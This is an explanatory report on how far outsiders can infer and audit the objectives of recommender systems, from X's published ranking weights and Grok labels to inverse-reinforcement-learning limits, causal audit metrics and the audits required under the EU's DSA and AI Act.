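With these weights, the parking dispute would score 0.47 and the garden photo 0.19, counting only likes, replies and viewing time. Each second of viewing adds 0.004, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code. The real system makes about 60 predictions per post and then adjusts the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, and the system may move one post from a little-known author up to around 15th or 16th place. Replies get a weight of 20 instead of 5 when they are to an original post whose author and the viewer follow each other. This rule is a value judgement in favour of conversation between acquaintances, which outsiders can now read and dispute.

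The weights change between releases, and tracking only one of them can be misleading. Mick, an X user who reads every release with the help of Anthropic's Claude, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026. That made the penalty 29% larger, but the weight on a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

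Even a complete list of weights would not include the launch metric, so it could not show what X's teams were trying to improve when they set the weight for a copied link at 20. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X's servers use the published values. In July 2026, Musk promised to invite independent reviewers to check the running system against the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a review would be direct evidence for an operation claim if the reviewers could choose what to inspect.

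### Language models in the pipeline

A factor can still influence a ranking through a model after the explicit rule for it is gone from the code. In early 2023, if an author had a paid checkmark, Twitter's code multiplied a post's score by 4 for the author's followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those multipliers no longer run in the 2025 version, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status as an input. The model may have learned to raise such posts, lower them or ignore the status, and only testing it could show which.

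Language models add to this problem. In the 2025 code, xAI's language model, Grok, can attach 13 labels and scores to each post. Some mark gore, spam or violence, and others rate whether a post is low-quality or "slop". Four filters can remove posts based on these labels. In 2023 Twitter used purpose-built classifiers for this, and researchers could at least study their design. Now researchers can read the filters' code but cannot see how Grok decides what counts as spam.

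The names of labels are little help in identifying the objective. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which was told that certain web addresses were on a "safety blocklist". The list included the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Publishing Grok's prompts and model would help, but running the model again on the same post might produce a different answer. X stores the labels Grok produces for each post and bases its decisions on that fixed record, so auditors need the stored labels as well as the prompts.

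These labels can also change the objective from post to post. According to Mick, the December release includes Grok labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and X says that predicted replies do not count towards the score of a post with the reply label. A reply would then be worth 5 or 20 on one post and nothing on another, depending on how a language model labels the post. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live, because the last switch that controls it is not in the public code.

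xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the repository's readme, describes a second use of Grok's technology in the newer system, a ranking model adapted from the design of Grok-1, an early version of Grok. For this reason, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, considers the newer code less transparent than it first appears. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he recalls that earlier versions openly revealed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas a bias inside a trained model would not be visible in the code. His concern is fair, but it applies more to the model's predictions than to the explicit weights X uses to combine them, which have been public since August.

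### Auditing the training labels

A code audit can miss a fault in a model's training data, such as the cost label in the American health algorithm. In *When the Label Ignores the Request*, Suresh (2026) looked for a similar fault in a public music recommendation dataset that teams used in a 2026 research competition.

The dataset consists of invented conversations in which one language model plays a listener and another plays the recommender. The track the recommender chooses next becomes the official correct answer for that turn, and competitors train their systems to predict it. When the listener asks for something moody for a late drive, many tracks would fit, so nobody can show that the official answer is wrong. Suresh therefore looked only at turns where the listener names an exact song, because a catalogue search can establish which track would satisfy the request.

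A simple program with no learned parts found 82 such requests among 8,000 turns. In 41 of them, the official answer was a different track. One listener asked for "Mothership Connection (Star Child)" by Parliament, and the official answer was "Intimate Connection" by Kleeer. These mismatches arose because the dataset's design limited the recommender to a pool of 16 to 32 tracks and barred repeats, so it often had to substitute another track. The share of these requests answered with a different track rose from about a sixth on the first turn to more than two thirds by turns five to eight, as the pool ran down.

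A system that learned these answers perfectly would ignore half of the exact requests. To test a remedy, Suresh kept every official answer but added the requested track as a second right answer in 1,873 of 121,592 training turns. A control model received the same signal that a listener had named a song, but learned only from the official answers. The corrected model put the requested track first in 66 of the 82 cases, against 46 for the control. Where the official answer conflicted with the request, the control left the requested track out of its top 20 in 18 cases, and the corrected model did so in one. The score on the official answers stayed practically the same (0.1914 against 0.1908).

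That last result is a reason to be wary of headline metrics. Exact requests made up 1% of the turns, so handling them well or badly would barely change a system's overall score. But Suresh notes that in real music searches, people mostly look for a particular item.

The method works only for requests whose answers someone can check. Suresh tried five other kinds of request and rejected all of them. Release dates in the catalogue mix up originals and reissues, for example, and none of 125 requests by mood or general description had a set of right answers that could be checked against the catalogue. Most of what a feed does resembles the mood requests, so an audit of this kind would probably leave most of a platform's labels untested. Where the method does apply, it needs few resources and is easy to repeat. Suresh published the verdict on each turn without the dialogue, and auditors of a real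 service could do the same to keep users' conversations private.

### What would close the gaps, and the case against releasing it

Bekavac and Mayer ask for the production value of every setting, including the values in each experiment, because different groups of users may get different formulas on the same day. They also want model cards for the language model's labels, with prompts and error rates, and a list of the pipelines in use, so that auditors do not waste time on abandoned code. Finally, they ask for dated versions that keep pace with the live system. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the older repository received two substantive updates in the following three years.

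Logs would be just as useful, because auditors could use them to recompute past rankings. To answer the checkmark question, X could run the same posts through its ranking model with and without the checkmark and publish the difference.

Platforms usually object that ranking logic is a trade secret. Bekavac and Mayer accept that this explains many of the gaps they found, but point out that outsiders cannot judge whether a particular omission deserves protection. The objection has become weaker for ranking weights since August 2026, when a large commercial platform published its own. A rival would also gain little from learning that X gives a copied link a weight of 20, because the number is meaningful only alongside X's predictions about its own users. The objection is stronger for trained models and user data, which a competitor could use directly.

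The other common objection is that people who know a formula will game it. An author who reads that a copied link counts as much as 40 likes may start asking readers to copy the link. Narayanan replied in 2023 that this is no argument against transparency in principle, because platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it, although he doubted that Twitter still had enough engineers to do so. The labels for posts that solicit replies and shares are one such defence. The objection is much stronger for spam and safety rules, because spammers can use a published threshold to stay just within the limit.

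Platforms could also show sensitive material to a few people without publishing it. Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators demand an explanation of how a very large platform's recommender works, and gives vetted researchers access to non-public data they need to study systemic risks. Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in Article 40 that excludes source code, but the DSA does not explicitly include it, so the first researchers to request a platform's code and production settings may have to argue that the law covers both.

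## Can the objective be inferred from what the system does?

Auditors who cannot see a platform's weights can still study its recommendations. They collect these through accounts they control or from volunteers, and often compare them with a simpler feed. These methods can show that an operator's statement is false and measure some of a feed's effects. Recovering the formula behind the feed is much harder, and often impossible.

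### Collecting recommendations from outside

Researchers set up simulated accounts, also called sock puppets, and run them with software. They decide what each account follows, watches and likes, and record what the platform recommends. If two accounts differ in only one respect, that difference probably explains any consistent difference between their feeds.

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used this design on TikTok. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows the user is a minor. For ten days, the researchers ran three pairs of accounts, each with a simulated minor and a simulated adult who shared the same interests, and used AI models to label 7,095 recommended videos. They found no sign that TikTok matched formal ads (those advertisers pay it to show) to the minors' interests. Other promotional videos shown to the minors did match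 their interests, including some that creators had not labelled as advertising. This match was five to eight times stronger than for formal ads shown to adults.

The audit tested a precise legal claim and did not refute it, although three pairs of accounts are a small sample. It also found a gap in the law, which covers only ads that the platform is paid to promote. It could not establish TikTok's objective, because the pattern fits both a system designed to target teenagers with hidden advertising and one that personalises every video and cannot identify which ones are advertising.

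Simulated accounts can also behave unlike people. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note in *Auditing the audits* (2024) that some automated YouTube accounts blindly followed recommendations, which real users don't do. Audits with such accounts found that watching conspiracy videos leads YouTube to recommend more of them, but studies of real browsing records suggest that recommendations are not the main reason people watch extreme content.

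Data donation avoids this problem by recording what real people see. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's Horus project offers a browser add-on that records volunteers' Twitter timelines and their reactions. By January 2024, it had captured more than 16.7 million tweets displayed to 739 active users, along with 91,129 likes. Such projects are expensive and intrusive, and people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

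With either kind of data, auditors need a baseline to compare the feed with. On Twitter they have usually chosen reverse chronological order, with the newest posts first. This baseline is simple but not neutral, because it favours people who post often.

### Why many formulas fit the same ranking

Even a perfect record of a feed is not enough to determine its formula. In the earlier example, a reply weight of 5 gave the parking dispute a score of 0.57 and the garden photo 0.35. If the operator multiplied every weight by ten, the scores would be 5.7 and 3.5, and the dispute would still come first. The order of any other posts would also stay the same, so an auditor can infer the ratios between weights from a ranking, but not their size.

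The system's behavior usually shows only a range for the ratios between the weights. Suppose an auditor somehow knew the predictions and the weights on likes and watch time. If the system ranked the dispute post first, the auditor could infer that the reply weight was above about 1.86, but not whether it was 2 or 200. Comparing more pairs of posts would narrow the range.

Correlated signals are a harder problem. People tend to share the posts they like, so a formula that rewards likes and one that rewards shares may produce nearly the same feed. The table shows four invented posts and three formulas.

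| Post | P(like) | P(share) | Likes only (weight 1) | Shares only (weight 10) | Both (weights 0.5 and 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.20 | 0.021 | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.205 |
| Holiday photo | 0.12 | 0.011 | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.115 |
| Match report | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Product recall | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.300 | 0.160 |

All three formulas rank the recipe first, the holiday photo second and the match report third. An auditor could collect thousands of posts like these and learn nothing about which formula the platform uses. The product recall, which people share without liking, distinguishes the formulas because the first ranks it last, the second ranks it first and the third ranks it second. An auditor therefore needs unusual posts, but has to guess which posts are unusual because the platform's predictions are hidden. If the platform predicts dozens of behaviours,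 an auditor may never be able to tell some combinations of them apart.

The launch metric is further out of reach, because companies with different launch metrics could arrive at identical weights and so at identical feeds.

### The theory of inferring objectives

Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied a more general version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. The aim is to recover a reward from a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. This reverses reinforcement learning, which turns a reward into a policy. For a recommender that plans several steps ahead, the situation might be a user's history so far, the action would be the next list of posts, and the reward would be the objective.

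Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. The set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention the extreme case of a reward that is the same for every action, which fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This produces a single answer, but it may not be the reward the designer used.

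*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that the ambiguity remains even with unlimited observations. If a system always acts optimally and, where several actions are equally good, uses each of them some of the time, its policy reveals only which actions are best in each situation. Any other reward with the same best actions fits the policy equally well, including the true reward multiplied by a positive number.

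A system that chooses better actions more often, with a known degree of randomness, gives away more, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Two kinds of change to the reward still leave no trace in its policy. The first moves reward between an action's possible results while keeping the action's average reward the same. The second, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation s and changes the reward R to

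R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a discount, between 0 and 1, on later rewards.

For example, suppose a video site's reward is one point per video watched, with γ = 0.9, and its users are either browsing or absorbed. Let Φ be 0 for browsing and 10 for absorbed. The new reward keeps the point per video but adds 9 points when a user becomes absorbed, subtracts 1 for every further step in that state, and subtracts 10 when the user goes back to browsing. These changes cancel out, even though they seem to reward drawing people in. If a user becomes absorbed and goes back to browsing at the next step, the changes add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and they also cancel in the long run if the user stays absorbed. Both rewards therefore lead to the same recommendations, so no audit of behaviour could tell them apart.

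In this example the ambiguity is harmless to users because their feeds would be the same either way. Moving reward between an action's possible results can cause more trouble. Skalse and colleagues show that if the results of some actions become more or less likely, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can take any average value for those actions. An auditor who inferred such a reward could not rely on it to predict what the system would do after its users' habits changed.

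Observing the system in several settings helps an auditor infer its objective. Cao and colleagues studied agents that balance reward against variety in their actions, with a known weight on variety. If two such agents have the same reward but discount future rewards at sufficiently different rates, or their actions have sufficiently different consequences, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. An auditor might try this with one platform in two countries where users respond differently. The auditor would first have to know that the platform pursues the same objective in both countries, which the audit is partly meant to establish.

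Inferring an objective from behaviour requires a model of how the objective produces that behaviour. For example, an auditor who assumed that a feed's order followed its scores would mistake the effect of a re-ranking rule for the effect of a scoring weight. Skalse and Abate (2024) examine how wrong models can lead to wrong conclusions in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

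### Refuting claims and changing inputs

Outsiders can still refute a stated objective if it is precise enough. If a platform says that a feed shows the newest posts first, a single older post above a newer one would refute the claim. TikTok's promise to weight behaviours by their "value to a user" is too vague to test this way.

Auditors can also find out which inputs change the output. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* that observation alone doesn't reliably show this. They imagine an Instagram user who watches only dog videos, even when the app suggests others. The feed becomes narrow because of the user's taste. To separate the algorithm's contribution from the user's, an auditor has to ask what the system would have recommended if the user had behaved differently.

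Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, turn such questions into measurements. The auditor chooses an intervention (what to change), an outcome (what to observe) and a way of reducing the outcome to one number. They define two families of metrics in this way. *Reachability* is the highest probability of seeing a given item that a user could achieve by changing their own ratings:

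reachability = max over f of P(item recommended after k steps | do(ratings follow f))

Here, f is a rule for rating whatever the system recommends, and "do" means that the auditor sets the ratings instead of waiting for them to occur. If the best rule would raise a film's chance of appearing from 1% to 20%, its reachability is 0.20. *Stability* concerns other people's influence, which the auditor measures by changing one user's ratings as disruptively as possible and recording how far another user's recommendations move.

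Both metrics have a future version and a past version. The future version shows whether a fan of cat videos who starts to engage with dog videos would soon get more dog videos. In the past version, the auditor changes the ratings in the user's history, retrains the system and checks whether today's recommendations change. If disliking cat videos last month would have led to a more varied feed today, the user had some control over how narrow their feed became.

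Sharma and colleagues tested the metrics on about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. They compared matrix factorisation, which describes each user and film with a short list of numbers, with a neural network that reads ratings in order. Matrix factorisation gave users more power to reach new films, but it also let other users disturb their recommendations more. Both systems learned from the same ratings, so such a difference can come from a model's design, which makes it weak evidence about the model's objective.

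An auditor can estimate the metrics without access to the code by repeatedly nudging the ratings slightly in both directions and measuring how the probabilities change. In the tests, this found less reachability than a method with full access to the model, so a black-box audit may understate users' control. The auditor still has to be able to intervene, and outsiders can't retrain a live platform on an edited history. They can use simulated accounts to approximate the future version of the metrics, by changing what an account watches and checking whether its feed changes accordingly.

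Changing one part of a system at a time can miss effects that appear only when several parts are changed together. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a film recommender with nine routes for finding candidates and asked why *Mary Poppins* had missed one user's top ten. Switching off one route alone made no difference. Switching off three others still left the film outside the top ten, but then switching off the first route as well moved it up to sixth place. That route had never suggested *Mary Poppins*, but it had supported competing films.

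Li and colleagues count a component as responsible if it can become decisive in this way. Across 258,809 cases from three datasets, switching off one component at a time found between 0.36% and 7.45% of the responsible components, depending on the set-up. Such tests require access to the system's internals, but tests with simulated accounts probably have the same limitation. If changing only an account's age has no effect on its feed, age might still matter in combination with something else.

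### Testing a feed against its baseline

An auditor can also ask how far a feed departs from what the user signed up for. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes this as a basis for regulation. The baseline feed contains only content the user has agreed to, such as posts from friends and followed pages. Cen, Mądry and Shah argue that this baseline gives users more control and spares lawmakers from defining acceptable content, which is legally difficult in the United States.

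The auditor needs black-box access to both the platform's filtering algorithm and the baseline algorithm, and can use invented users to protect privacy. For each test user, the procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor obtains a filtered feed and a baseline feed of equal length, m posts.
2. The auditor shuffles the two feeds' labels, so that neither is marked as the baseline.
3. The auditor fits the same statistical model to each feed, which gives two estimates of its parameters.
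4. The auditor computes the distance between the estimates, and the platform fails if the distance reaches a threshold for any test user.

In the simplest case, the model has one parameter θ, such as the share of political posts. The auditor computes the distance (θ₁ − θ₂)² / (θ(1 − θ)) twice, once with θ = θ₁ and once with θ = θ₂. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 2 × 3.84 / m. If 20% of the baseline feed and 40% of the filtered feed is political, the two distances are 0.25 and about 0.17.

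| Posts in each feed | Political posts, baseline and filtered | Larger distance | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 and 12 | 0.250 | 0.256 | Pass |
| 100 | 20 and 40 | 0.250 | 0.077 | Fail |

The platform doubles the share of political posts in both cases, but 30 posts are too few to rule out chance. Cen and colleagues prove that if a platform's two feeds come from the same distribution, then as the feeds grow longer, the platform will fail the test for a given test user with probability no higher than the chosen rate. The proof covers an idealised version of the test, and the practical version replaces one unknown quantity with estimates. The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, so a pass on short feeds is only weak evidence that the two feeds come from the same distribution.

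The proof also assumes that the posts in a feed are independent draws from a single distribution. Real feeds violate this when, for example, they space out posts by the same author. The test can only detect differences that its model measures, so if the model only counts political posts, the test would miss a feed that had become angrier without becoming more political. The auditor has to trust that the algorithm the platform submits is the one its users get.

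An auditor can infer little about the objective from a pass, since Cen and colleagues show that under some conditions a platform can comply without losing revenue or engagement. They also acknowledge that a user who follows conspiracy theorists has a baseline full of conspiracy theories, and a filtered feed just as full of them would pass the test.

### Auditing a platform whose objective is known

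Outsiders cannot check whether an audit of a real platform reached the right answer, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti built a simulated platform and wrote its objective themselves. They trained models on the donated Twitter data to predict likes and retweets, and ranked tweets by the sum of the two probabilities. They then generated timelines for 6,363 real French accounts over 15 days in March 2023, along with reverse chronological timelines for comparison.

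The results depended heavily on how they set up the audit. The table shows the median age of the tweets that users would see.

| Audit set-up | Chronological feed | Engagement feed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that follow 10 to 100 others | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Accounts that follow realistic numbers | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Sessions of 10 tweets | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
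| Sessions of 50 tweets | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

Most of the variation between rows comes from the baseline, since the engagement feed hardly changes. An audit whose accounts follow few people would therefore understate how much older the tweets in the engagement feed are than those in the baseline. In an earlier audit of Twitter, each simulated account followed between 55 and 59 others, whereas three quarters of real users follow more than 150. An audit that covers only the top ten tweets would overstate the age difference. Horus users read a median of 30 tweets per session.

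The political results give a stronger reason not to infer an objective from its effects. Across all users, the engagement feed showed tweets by far-right members of parliament 69.6% more often than the chronological feed did. The formula contained only likes and retweets, but an auditor could have taken this result as evidence of a preference for the far right. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided users by political leaning, they found that the feed mostly favoured politicians close to each user's own views. Far-left users saw 42.2% more tweets from communist members of parliament and 30.8% fewer from the centrist governing party.

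In one odd exception, far-left users also saw more tweets from some far-right politicians. Both groups were strongly hostile to elites on a second political scale, which helped to explain this. The choice of measure could also reverse a finding. Among far-left users, the number who saw at least one tweet from the far-left party LFI was 9.7% lower in the engagement feed, but the total number of LFI tweets they saw was 34.4% higher.

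Unlike Twitter, the simulated system did not learn from users' reactions or recommend posts from accounts they did not follow. Its figures therefore can't be used to correct those of any real audit, but the simulation shows that an auditor can measure amplification accurately and still be wrong about its cause.

### When the platform optimises the audit's own metric

Some regulators want to judge platforms by how much harmful content their recommenders show. An auditor can measure this without knowing the recommender's objective. But once the auditor publishes the metric, the platform can optimise for it. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines when a good score still guarantees low exposure to harm.

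Suppose a harmful video has two possible thumbnails, and an automated classifier gives the video a harm score of 0.95 with one and 0.15 with the other. If an auditor approves any platform whose average score is at most 0.20, a platform could show only harmful videos like this one and still pass by using the lower-scoring thumbnails.

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group versions with the same meaning and give every version the highest score in its group. They proved that the following inequality then holds for any mix of items the platform shows:

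H ≤ M / α + η

H is the true share of recommendations that are harmful, M is the average score after the repair, and α is the lowest repaired score among the harmful groups. The last term, η, allows for items the auditor has labelled wrongly. In a synthetic catalogue with α = 0.85 and no labelling errors, an average repaired score of 0.20 guarantees that at most 23.5% of recommendations are harmful. The researchers also computed what a platform would do if it maximised its own benefit while keeping M at or below 0.20.

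| How the audit scores an item | Harmful share of recommendations | Benefit to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| By its own score | 100% | 0.820 |
| By the average score in its group | 14.6% | 0.683 |
| By the highest score in its group | 7.4% | 0.672 |

The guarantee holds whatever the platform is trying to maximise, but only under several conditions. The auditor must publish the groups in advance, and the versions in each group must be equally harmful, or η must be large enough to cover any difference. η cannot be an average error rate, because a platform could concentrate its recommendations on the few items that the auditor got wrong. The classifier must also recognise at least one version of every harmful item. If the best score in some harmful group were only 0.05, the inequality would allow a harmful share of up to 400%, so it would not limit the share.

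Burnat and Davidson tested the method only on synthetic scores, so nobody yet knows how large α and η would be on a real platform. They also leave out several other kinds of manipulation. For example, a platform could lobby over which versions belong together, or invent a disguise that the published rules do not cover.

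## What do impact assessments and legally required audits establish?

Outside researchers are limited to what a platform reveals, but a law can make the operator answer questions, hand over documents and pay for an audit. An impact assessment is a structured set of questions that an organisation answers about its own system, usually before using it. In a mandatory audit, an outside firm checks whether the organisation has met its legal duties.

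### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make, or help officials make, decisions about matters such as benefits and permits.

The project team answers roughly a hundred questions, and an online tool turns most of the answers into points. A project gains risk points if, for example, its decisions are hard to reverse or its algorithm is hard to explain. It gains mitigation points for steps such as consulting outsiders, testing the data for bias and letting people appeal. The risk score is the project's risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If the team earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The final score puts the project in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%.

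Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for a training grant, and the risk score is 56%. That is Level III, where a person must make the final decision. With enough mitigation points, the score falls to 0.85 × 56% = 47.6%, which is Level II, where the software may decide alone. The department can earn those points by improving its procedures, without changing the formula that assesses applicants.

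Several questions in the assessment concern the system's objective. The team explains why it is automating, such as to clear a backlog, cut costs or make better decisions. It also describes the needs the system should meet, the criteria the system applies to people's data and what the output means. Departments publish the results, so outsiders can later compare these answers with what the system does.

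But in its answers, the team mainly states the objective in its own words. The makers of the American health algorithm could have answered such questions truthfully without revealing that cost was a poor measure of illness. The directive also covers only federal departments, not commercial feeds or the software that schools buy.

### The AI Act and educational software

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches duties to a list of uses that it treats as high-risk. Social media feeds are not on the list, but four uses in education are:

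- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a student learns next
- assessing the level of education that a person should receive or can access
- detecting forbidden behaviour during tests

The second entry probably covers much adaptive learning software, because a program that estimates what a student knows and then picks the next exercise uses an evaluation to steer learning. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, and a running estimate of one student's ability may well count as profiling.

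The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new date of 2 December 2027, which would give schools and their suppliers 16 more months to prepare.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers students' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A tutoring program in an EU school therefore can't use a webcam to measure students' excitement and try to maximise it.

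For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work between the organisation that uses the system and the company that makes it. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. A state school that adopted a covered tutoring program would have to describe:

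1. how it will use the program, in line with the program's intended purpose
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which groups of people the program is likely to affect
4. what harm those groups might suffer
5. how people will oversee the program
6. what the school will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints

The first and fourth items come closest to describing the objective. For example, a school might write that the program helps students master fractions and that slower students could get stuck repeating easy exercises. The school would not have to explain why the mastery threshold is 0.95, and it may not know.

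The maker has to be more specific. Its technical documentation must describe what the system is designed to optimise for, how much the different parameters matter, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. No other legal duty discussed here so directly requires a description of the implemented objective. But the maker does not have to publish this documentation, and for educational uses it assesses its own compliance without an outside body. Authorities can demand the documents, and can get the source code if documents and tests are not enough. How much anyone else learns about the objective will therefore depend on how often authorities ask for this material.

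### Assessment, mitigation and audit under the DSA

The Digital Services Act covers the large feeds that the AI Act's list leaves out. Its main duties for very large platforms follow a yearly sequence:

- **Article 34, risk assessment.** The platform looks for "systemic risks" from its own service, at least once a year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must consider how the design of its recommender influences them.
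- **Article 35, mitigation.** The platform takes measures against those risks that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.
- **Article 37, audit.** An independent firm, which the platform chooses and pays, assesses whether the platform met its duties under the DSA. The platform publishes the report and explains how it will respond to any recommendations.

The four groups of systemic risk are the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to democratic processes and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors or mental well-being. A platform must find out whether its design contributes to these harms and reduce them if it does, but it does not have to prove that its objective is good.

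"Harm to mental well-being" is too vague to test as it stands. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, proposed an audit process that breaks such risks into concrete scenarios. It has four steps:

1. **Plan.** The auditors study the platform and decide who should take part, such as developers, researchers, lawyers and representatives of the people affected.
2. **Define scenarios.** They describe who might suffer harm, what the harm is, which part of the platform is involved and what could follow. In one example, a young adult in a personal crisis sees an excessive amount of content about self-harm in a recommended timeline, and the wider result is more mental health crises among young adults. One risk can produce many scenarios, so the auditors choose the most important.
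3. **Measure.** They develop several ways to test the scenario, from reading code to surveying users, and pick the best.
4. **Evaluate.** They analyse the results and write a report that lets others repeat the tests and recommends changes.

In the second step, auditors must also specify which recommender they mean. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six features on YouTube that recommend content, including the homepage, search and autoplay, each with its own development team and objectives. An audit of "YouTube's objective" would therefore have to cover several objectives.

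An auditor who repeats the same scenario a year later can find out whether a new safeguard helped, without knowing the ranking formula. In *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) compared audits in two fields and similarly found that auditors can sometimes do useful work without a platform's help, but that its support makes precise findings about causes much more feasible. Somebody still has to choose the scenarios, and harms that nobody thought to describe go untested.

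### Four audit reports and one duty

The first DSA audits appeared in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them, about 180 pages in total. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG had audited TikTok. Two of the researchers read each report in full, and the team compared how the auditors checked the same duties on recommender options, advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data.

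All four audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking matters other than past financial statements. It gives auditors five main ways to gather evidence: they can inspect documents, code or settings, watch a procedure, question people, get confirmation from third parties, or repeat a procedure themselves. Solarova and colleagues argue that these techniques suit systems that stay much the same until someone deliberately changes them. A working control on payments will probably still work next week, but a recommender learns from new data and goes through constant experiments, so a test result from one day may not hold the next.

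Auditors differed most clearly on user control. Article 27(3) of the DSA requires platforms that offer several recommender options to let users select and change their preferred one at any time.

| Platform and auditor | What the auditor reported doing | What this could establish |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | The options had some effect at that moment |
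| Facebook and Instagram, EY | Checked that users could find, select and change an option in the app | The options existed and were easy to reach |
| TikTok, KPMG | Sought evidence that the options changed the recommendations properly throughout the period, and could not get enough | Whether they worked all year remained unknown |

A platform could pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a feed had an option to rank posts without profiling, but a fault meant that choosing it changed nothing. The check reported for Facebook could have missed this fault, because the option was there. The comparison reported for YouTube should have caught the fault if it was present on the day of the test. Only a test over time, like the one KPMG attempted, would find a fault that came and went. EY used both of the weaker tests, so the firm's name alone is not enough to predict how thorough a check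 will be.

Auditors differed in similar ways on the other duties. The ban on showing minors profiling-based ads applies where a platform has "reasonable certainty" about a user's age. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate. Meta's auditors took "reasonable certainty" to mean the user's stated age. To check compliance with the ban on ads based on sensitive data, TikTok's auditors tested whether the system blocked ads with forbidden keywords, while Meta's relied partly on contracts that made advertisers responsible for their own data.

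Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted the limits of their evidence, while the other platforms received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. If admitting these limits leads to a worse result for the client, auditors have a reason to be less open about them.

The pattern rests on very little evidence. KPMG audited only TikTok in this sample, so the auditor's habits can't be separated from the platform's behaviour. The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical, so the sample is closer to three cases than four. The first round of audits covered eight social media platforms, and the sample left out X, whose auditor was the most critical. The researchers also saw only the public versions of the reports, and could check what auditors reported doing but not what they did. KPMG may also have been right, because an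 auditor without enough evidence should not give a positive conclusion. The weak evidence for some of the positive conclusions is more worrying.

Solarova and colleagues suggest that regulators add tests with simulated users to conventional audits. Their example resembles the TikTok test with simulated minors and adults in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, but runs for 20 days. If the minors do not see significantly fewer ads matched to their interests than the adults do, the auditors conclude that the platform profiles minors. That rule is too harsh, because a small or noisy test could miss a real difference and fail a platform that does not profile minors. It would be better for auditors to set in advance how much matching they would expect by chance, and test against that.

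Tests with simulated users can reveal errors that an auditor would miss by relying on a platform's own documents and explanations. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

### What the auditors declined to judge

Most of the first audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) were weakest on the duties most relevant to a recommender's objective. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examines EY's report on YouTube. EY inspected the recommender's documentation and code and found that its main parameters matched those listed in YouTube's public Transparency Center. This is a useful check that the disclosed parameters exist, but it does not establish that the recommender pursues its stated objective. EY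 stated that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems".

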